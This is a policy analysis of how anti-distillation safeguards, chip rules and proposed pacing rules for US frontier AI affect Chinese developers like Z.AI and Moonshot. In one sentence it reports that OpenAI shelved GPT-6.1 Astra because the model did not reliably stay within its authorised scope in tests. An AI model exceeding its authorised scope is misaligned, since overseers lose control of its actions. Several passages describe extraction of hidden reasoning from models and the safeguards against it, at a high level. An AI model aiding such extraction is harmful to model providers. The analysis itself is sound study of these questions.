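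Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, because not enough is available in China to replace it. Kimi K4 might then come out around mid-2027. In the full version of the report on Boursorama, another person said that safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot. As Claude and GPT became harder to use, Moonshot began collecting data from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become attractive sources.

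Reuters presented all this as evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese AI development. The individual claims are narrower:

| Claim | Who made it | Cause | Already happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 is behind schedule | Two people | See next two rows | Yes |
| Safeguards partly delayed GLM-5.5 | One of the two | Company safeguards | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027 | The same person | Chip control | No |
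| Moonshot's release interval may double | A person familiar with its operations | Chip control | No |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot | Another person | Company safeguards | Yes |

The claim that safeguards have already slowed companies down relies on one unnamed source for each company. The longest delay, a doubling of the time between Moonshot's releases, is a forecast about chips, not distillation.

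The sources' motives are unknown. Someone close to a late project might rather blame American companies than colleagues. But the sources were also admitting that their companies depend on American outputs, which is embarrassing, especially for Moonshot. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture and not from distillation. If those changes fully explained the improvements, losing access to Claude and GPT shouldn't have slowed the company much. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can design a better architecture and still use answers from American models in post-training. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

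The observed delay was also small. Reuters published its report four days before the end of the month in which Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5. A release in late December would have been about a month late. The illustrative model predicts a delay of roughly this size. After six months without any American outputs, a follower would be about one extra month behind if its own work supplies 9 of its 15 points a year, and about two if it supplies 3. But AI projects often run a month late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the model Z.AI had been building on.

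Two American measures, the safeguards and the rule on rented chips, were affecting these companies at nearly the same time. The chip rule took effect only a week before the Reuters report and gave existing operators until February to get a licence, so it is unlikely to have caused a delay that people were already describing. Z.AI might have lost some computing power earlier if suppliers expected the rule, though Reuters doesn't report this. The safeguards are therefore the more plausible explanation for the delay so far, but the chip rule would better explain a long delay in 2027.

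GLM-5.4 weakens the case for the safeguards. Z.AI released it three days before the Reuters report, using an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts against distillation affect post-training, so they mainly delay the intermediate releases between flagships, whereas limits on computing power delay the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. If he is right, the safeguards should have delayed GLM-5.4 at least as much as GLM-5.5, but only GLM-5.4 came out. Perhaps Z.AI had planned GLM-5.4 for an earlier date, or released it to fill the gap. Even so, its success is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of training data.

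The next year may provide better evidence, because the companies differ in how much they rely on foreign chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. If Moonshot falls behind much faster than Z.AI after February, the chip rule is probably responsible. A similar slowdown at both would point more towards the loss of access to model outputs, especially if they recovered after finding other models whose outputs they could train on.

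Even if Reuters' sources are right, they describe the effect of safeguards that no government had ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt and that both companies have a commercial interest in keeping. The report therefore supports only part of the claim about national rules. It suggests that followers gain enough from American outputs to notice losing them, and that the available substitutes, including Google's and Meta's models, didn't immediately make up the loss. It can't show that a law would have kept more outputs from them than the companies already did.

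Fudan University's analysis, written in May, also predicted that the American measures would cause trouble at first, with higher costs in the late stages of training and a shortage of good synthetic data. It made this prediction even though it mostly argues that Americans exaggerate the importance of distillation. In the longer term, it predicted that the measures would push Chinese developers to do more original work.

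### Who the restrictions miss

When each company makes its own rules, the least strict one largely determines what a developer training on other companies' model outputs can get, because that developer needs only one good model to learn from. Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta illustrates this gap, the biggest in such a system. A law that applied to every American developer could close it, and that is probably the main thing government could add to the companies' own efforts.

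Foreign subsidiaries are another gap. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google through subsidiaries in Singapore. The Pentagon lists all three as having likely links to the Chinese military, but American export law didn't stop their subsidiaries from buying the services. Chip rules are stricter, since they cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere. Subsidiaries may use most of what they buy for ordinary business, and a purchase alone isn't evidence of distillation.

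Resellers cause a similar problem, because the model's developer may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Stricter checks on direct customers then have little effect unless resellers have to make the same checks.

The Atlantic Council compares these restrictions to those on spyware, whose market it studied for the period 1992 to 2024. When one government restricted their exports, spyware companies set up subsidiaries in other countries, and lists of banned names soon went out of date. The Council recommends that AI companies and their resellers find out who ultimately owns each customer, and that allied governments adopt similar rules. An American rule that also covered subsidiaries would apply to more customers, but a customer with no visible link to China could still pass on a model's answers.

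Access rules still have some effect despite these gaps. In the illustrative model, a ban keeps half its effect when there is a leak through one Chinese developer that publishes its weights. If the remaining routes are slow, expensive or unreliable, followers will get fewer answers, and later.

### Whether distillation is illegal

Companies could also try to enforce their restrictions in court. The outcome would probably depend on how the distiller got access to the model, which Lee identifies as the central legal question in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*. Training on the model's outputs afterwards is much harder to challenge.

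Sokhansanj doesn't think copyright protects a model's answers, and he adds that distillation doesn't copy the model's code. He also finds patents a poor fit and notes that the AI companies haven't claimed otherwise.

Sokhansanj considers a trade secret claim against distillers weak but not impossible. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed such a claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the copied quotes together revealed a large part of a company's private database. However, that case also involved copied software, and ordinary answers from Claude aren't entries in a secret database. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the position would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic later said that Z.AI had extracted reasoning from Claude, which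 may strengthen the trade secret argument if that reasoning was hidden from ordinary customers.

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms of service generally isn't enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law as applying to people who enter parts of a system closed to them, and not to people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Under that interpretation, a developer that returns under a false identity after the provider has cut it off may be violating the law. Sokhansanj cites another case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website.

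A legal victory might have little effect in China. Just Security notes that American prosecutors would find it hard to enforce an indictment against someone there, whichever law they used. Legal action would be more effective against resellers and subsidiaries with staff or property in countries that cooperate with the United States.

### Costs for other users and open models

Restrictions also affect people who have nothing to do with Chinese developers. When a company hides its model's reasoning, paying customers lose a way to check how the model reached an answer. Identity checks take time and require customers to give more information. Software that looks for distillation may flag legitimate work, because a researcher testing a model on a benchmark sends thousands of similar questions in a short time.

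H.R. 8283 would write this risk into law. As introduced, it would let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume, timing and pattern of the queries, and from a focus on particular capabilities. It also covers foreigners from any country who conduct an extraction attack. A university team in Canada that trained a small open model on an American model's answers, in breach of the terms of service, could in principle end up on the public list. The bill exempts training that the provider permits, so the team's position would depend on how each company writes and enforces its terms.

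Open-model research has often relied on companies tolerating the use of their models' outputs for training. Fudan University mentions Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models that researchers trained on material from OpenAI's models. Sokhansanj worries that a broad right to control outputs would stop such models from competing and concentrate AI in a few companies, which themselves learned from published research and other people's writing. He wants the government to help companies detect fraudulent accounts and share information, and to protect them from antitrust law when they do. He also wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities before Congress considers stronger measures.

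Researchers who lose access to closed American models can use open-weight ones instead. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the best teacher models were DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, so strict rules on the outputs of American models could make American and European researchers more dependent on Chinese models.

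## Rules that slow or delay frontier models

A pacing rule leaves followers less to learn from American models, even if they have unlimited access to them. The claim that such a rule would slow Chinese developers as well as American ones predates the dispute over distillation. People first made it in reply to warnings that regulation would let China take the lead.

### The slipstream argument

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies so much that China or someone else made faster progress. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) called such fears overblown in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs. They argued that Chinese language models relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, so if innovation slowed elsewhere, China's efforts would probably slow too, "like a slower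 cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream".

Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding that China's models were at least two or three years behind. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations. Toner, Xiao and Ding also found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones.

This evidence is now dated. Epoch AI's later measurements put the longest Chinese lag since 2023 at 14 months, so either the researchers overestimated the gap or it closed quickly. The article also described a different mechanism, in which followers learned from published papers rather than from a model's answers. When Toner testified to the Senate three years later, distillation had become the main topic.

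### "America First" and the calls for pacing

The argument came up again in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The Substack post *America First* discussed whether the effort had to be international.

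The post notes that some people believe both that China might overtake the United States if American companies slowed down and that Chinese companies have advanced by copying public American models. If the second belief is right, Chinese developers may be racing to keep up but unable to take the lead once American models stop improving. Slowing those models might then slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. The post adds that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much, which would preserve the American lead.

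The post acknowledges that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including Gavin Leech's rough estimate for Kimi K3, and calls the whole argument "all speculation". It also credits Chinese teams with techniques that American companies have since adopted. It concludes that if American capabilities turned out to account for a large share of foreign releases, unilateral action might be nearly as effective as global action, and much faster.

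The two beliefs don't really conflict. A follower can owe much of its speed to the leader and still pass a leader that stops, provided its own work moves it forward at all. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to water-skiers behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but "never overtake it". A water-skier sinks when the boat stops, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without a teacher in post-training, suggests that Chinese developers could keep making progress if the leader stopped.

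In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined calls for pacing by asking AI companies to slow their rate of advance, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead, as quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

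### How much followers would lose

Other writers have since tried to replace the tweets with estimates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. These figures build on a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

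ChinaTalk considers the full benefit of following the leader somewhat larger, since distillation is only one way to learn from it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. In the illustrative model of a leader and a follower, the lag also doubles if outputs supply half of what followers learn.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because DeepSeek's experiments used small student models and the conversion from computing power to months is little more than a rule of thumb. For instance, Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would equal 14 to 29 months, and distillation and everything else that helps China would have to account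 for 8 to 22 months instead of 6.5.

AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development completely, China would need about a year to catch up from its present lag of four to eight months. It expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

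One objection is that China does plenty of its own research. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers grew up and trained there. Beren Millidge, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), adds that American companies also train on a teacher's output, since they pay human experts to write down their reasoning. China has such experts too and could hire them if it had to.

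China's numbers of papers and researchers show that it can do research, but not how fast it would advance without frontier models to follow. Researchers also need chips. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Millidge argues that the importance of reinforcement learning makes a teacher model's answers matter less, while Hindustan Times concludes that they matter more, because a follower can copy skills that the leader spent heavily to acquire.

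Both could be right, since DeepSeek's experiments suggest that a teacher model matters most to developers with small base models. Slower progress in American frontier models would therefore probably hurt developers with few chips more than Alibaba or ByteDance.

Interconnected makes a similar point about release rules. Asked whether regulated, delayed or gated releases of models such as Mythos and Fable would change the situation, it answers "Not really", because some Chinese laboratories don't need distillation and the rest would recover from losing it. That prediction covers only training on model outputs, but a rule that slowed American research would reduce the other spillovers too.

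The timing is a more serious problem for the claim. If American development stopped, Chinese models would keep improving for months by learning from models already on sale. In the illustrative model, a follower that makes 9 points of progress a year on its own catches up after nine months. Its progress slows along the way, but the public would mostly see the gap closing. That could make the policy hard to sustain in Washington. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, has said that "every month counts".

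AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It thinks a domestic slowdown can gain a year or so at most, compared with years or even decades for an international one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States would keep its main advantage throughout a slowdown, because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which Parrack thinks makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On these figures, the American company could match its rival's research with under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This is good reason to think that the United States wouldn't permanently lose its lead by slowing down, but no reason to expect China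 to slow down.

China's government could also respond in ways unrelated to outputs. AI Futures Project thinks Beijing might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions. The Chinese experts Qi quotes in the state-run Global Times see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. If Beijing saw an American slowdown as an opportunity and funded more research, that research could make up for whatever followers lost.

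### Slower development and later release

A laboratory can advance internally while followers see nothing new, so a rule's effect depends on whether it slows development or release. ChinaTalk analyses two cases. In one, the government limits the resources companies can use for research, such as computing power or AI systems that automate it. In the other, companies keep developing at full speed but hold each model back longer for safety tests.

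Limits on research slow both the internal and the released frontier. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. A rule that halved the computing power American laboratories use for research would shorten their lead by about three months, and a three-quarters cut would shorten it by about six and a half.

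AI Futures Project proposes a much stricter rule that would apply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Followers might find it easier to buy answers under this rule because companies would have more capacity to sell, but the models producing those answers would improve slowly.

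Another AI Futures Project proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. They could sell the model in the meantime, so the public would get new models before the companies used them to develop successors, which the group welcomes. But unless an access rule prevented it, a Chinese developer could use the newest American model for its own research months before the company that made it could.

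Delayed releases affect followers differently. Suppose every American company starts holding its models back for six months, so that nothing new comes out during that time. In the illustrative model, with the follower's own work again supplying 9 points a year, Chinese models come within two months of the best American model on sale, and their pace drops below 11 points a year. China's lag behind American companies' internal models would have grown from seven months to eight, even though China would appear from benchmarks to have nearly caught up. After releases resumed, the lag would approach 13 months.

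ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by simpler reasoning. If following gains China about six months, a six-month release delay deprives it of about six months of new models, so the true gap holds steady or even widens. This kind of slowdown best fits the hope in *America First* of holding back other countries while keeping the American lead. But ChinaTalk points out that it isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. Safety researchers would have longer to test each model before its public release, but companies would develop the next one just as quickly.

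### Two models that companies held back

Two companies have held back models for safety reasons, though no law required it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access because the model was skilled at hacking. Most developers, including Chinese ones, could not use it.

Followers could still find a frontier model to train on, however. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, matched Mythos in computer security, as well as reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic also sold other strong models. The restriction is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every company had to hold back at once.

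OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The decision followed pauses in training. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so this case involves both slower development and a delayed release.

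It is too early to see any effect of this on Chinese models, and the effect would be hard to recognise. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had already come out. In November, Reuters' sources blamed the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot on safeguards against distillation and the rule on rented chips, not on a shortage of new American models.

A company that holds back alone also can't do much to slow the released frontier. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company waits, its competitors can release something better and win over its customers and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Chinese developers can then train on the competitors' models instead. A law that bound all American companies could prevent this, so its effect might be much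 larger than anything that followed these two decisions.

### What tests of hacking skill can show

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, the field where companies have held back most. The best open-weight model was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

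This gap of four to seven months doesn't measure the effect of restricted releases alone. Anthropic sold both Opus models to the public, so the comparison shows how quickly Z.AI matched models it could query. GLM-5.2 came out only about two months after Mythos Preview, so much of its training was probably over before Mythos Preview's release. The gap also narrowed while American models, chip rules and Chinese methods were all changing, and there is no comparable group of developers that kept full access.

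AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. How long they take to do so would be a better test of the restriction's effect. At the old rate, an open-weight model should equal Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A much longer wait could be an effect of the restriction, but the size of the jump, tighter safeguards and a shortage of chips could also explain it.

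Kimi K3 came out in July, too early to settle the question. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, and "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

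| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse on the institutes' hacking tests than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. The institutes switched such filters off when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that ordinary customers can't use. If The Decoder is right, a company can withhold one dangerous skill from developers who train on its model's outputs while still selling access to the model's other skills.

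This is The Decoder's interpretation, not a finding by the institutes. K3 would probably have trailed anyway, because it came out three months after one of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 also counts against the idea. Anthropic has accused its developer, Z.AI, of distilling Claude too, yet GLM-5.2 lags by four to seven months in hacking, which is no longer than the average lag of Chinese models across all subjects. Testing the explanation would require K3's lag in months in both hacking and ordinary programming.

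### What existing safety laws cost

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed AI safety laws, but the people arguing about pacing rely on estimates and hypothetical rules. They cite no measurements of how an existing safety law has affected a foreign developer's progress, though this may only be because nobody has looked. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

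There are also reasons to expect any effect through model outputs to be tiny. According to Alexander, California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law all require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models should follow, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Companies can do all this without slowing their research much.

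He puts the cost of the tests at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delays might bring the total to 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for the next round of laws. Together these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. At his rate of one to two years for a factor of ten, that would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

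Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the American advantage from tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would be a loss of 8 to 17 months. He concedes that ten rules that each added 10% would matter, and by this conversion they would together cause a delay of five to ten months. His percentages are rough guesses, but even if the true figures were several times higher, the laws he describes would hardly decide the race.

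Alexander and *America First* both suggest that the United States can regulate AI without losing to China, but their reasons differ and don't reinforce each other. A law that delays American models by less than a week, as Alexander estimates, can't noticeably slow the Chinese developers who learn from those models. His estimate wouldn't apply to a law strict enough to slow those developers.

Safety laws can also affect followers in ways that don't depend on training on American outputs. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander thinks such requirements could make theft harder. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so Chinese developers that sell there have to comply.

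### How access rules and pacing rules work against each other

A pacing rule can slow foreign developers through model outputs only if they still depend on those outputs. The better access rules work, the less a later US slowdown can affect foreign developers this way. This is an inference from the argument in *America First*, and most supporters of pacing take the opposite view of access rules.

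Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible so that there is room to slow down, and Anthropic wants to disrupt distillation partly for that reason. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make them more comfortable with pacing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation from everything China gets from the United States because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

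The illustrative model shows when each side is right. It again assumes that half of what followers learn from the leader comes from model outputs. The last column adds the possibility that followers respond to a ban by building up their own research.

| | Outputs available | Outputs cut off | Outputs cut off, more research of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers' own progress, points a year | 9 | 9 | 12 |
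| Lag before the leader slows | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Their pace a year after the leader slows from 15 to 10 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Time to overtake a leader that stays at 10 | Never | Never | 32 months |
| Time to draw level if the leader stops | 9 months | 18 months | 8 months |

If followers can't replace frontier model outputs, a ban on training on them doubles the time that a halt can safely last, as its supporters hope. It also makes followers respond more slowly to changes in the leader's pace. If followers do replace the outputs, the ban has no long-run benefit, and they can overtake the leader during a permanent slowdown that would previously have held them back.

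Some Chinese commentators expect Chinese developers to adapt. Xiao Qian, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, writes that tighter foreign controls are speeding up efforts to strengthen domestic innovation. Hindustan Times warns that American companies may regret cutting off their rivals. Interconnected suggests that letting some distillation continue might keep a competitor behind, but concedes that resourceful people can surpass the model they learned from, whether or not they can keep learning from its outputs.

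The choice is becoming a practical one because access is already getting harder. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The safeguards may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well. The tools that Claude calls often run on the customer's own computer, so the customer can record every step and check the resulting code. Chinese developers could therefore stay dependent on American models for programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, even after the companies have made many other skills hard to copy.
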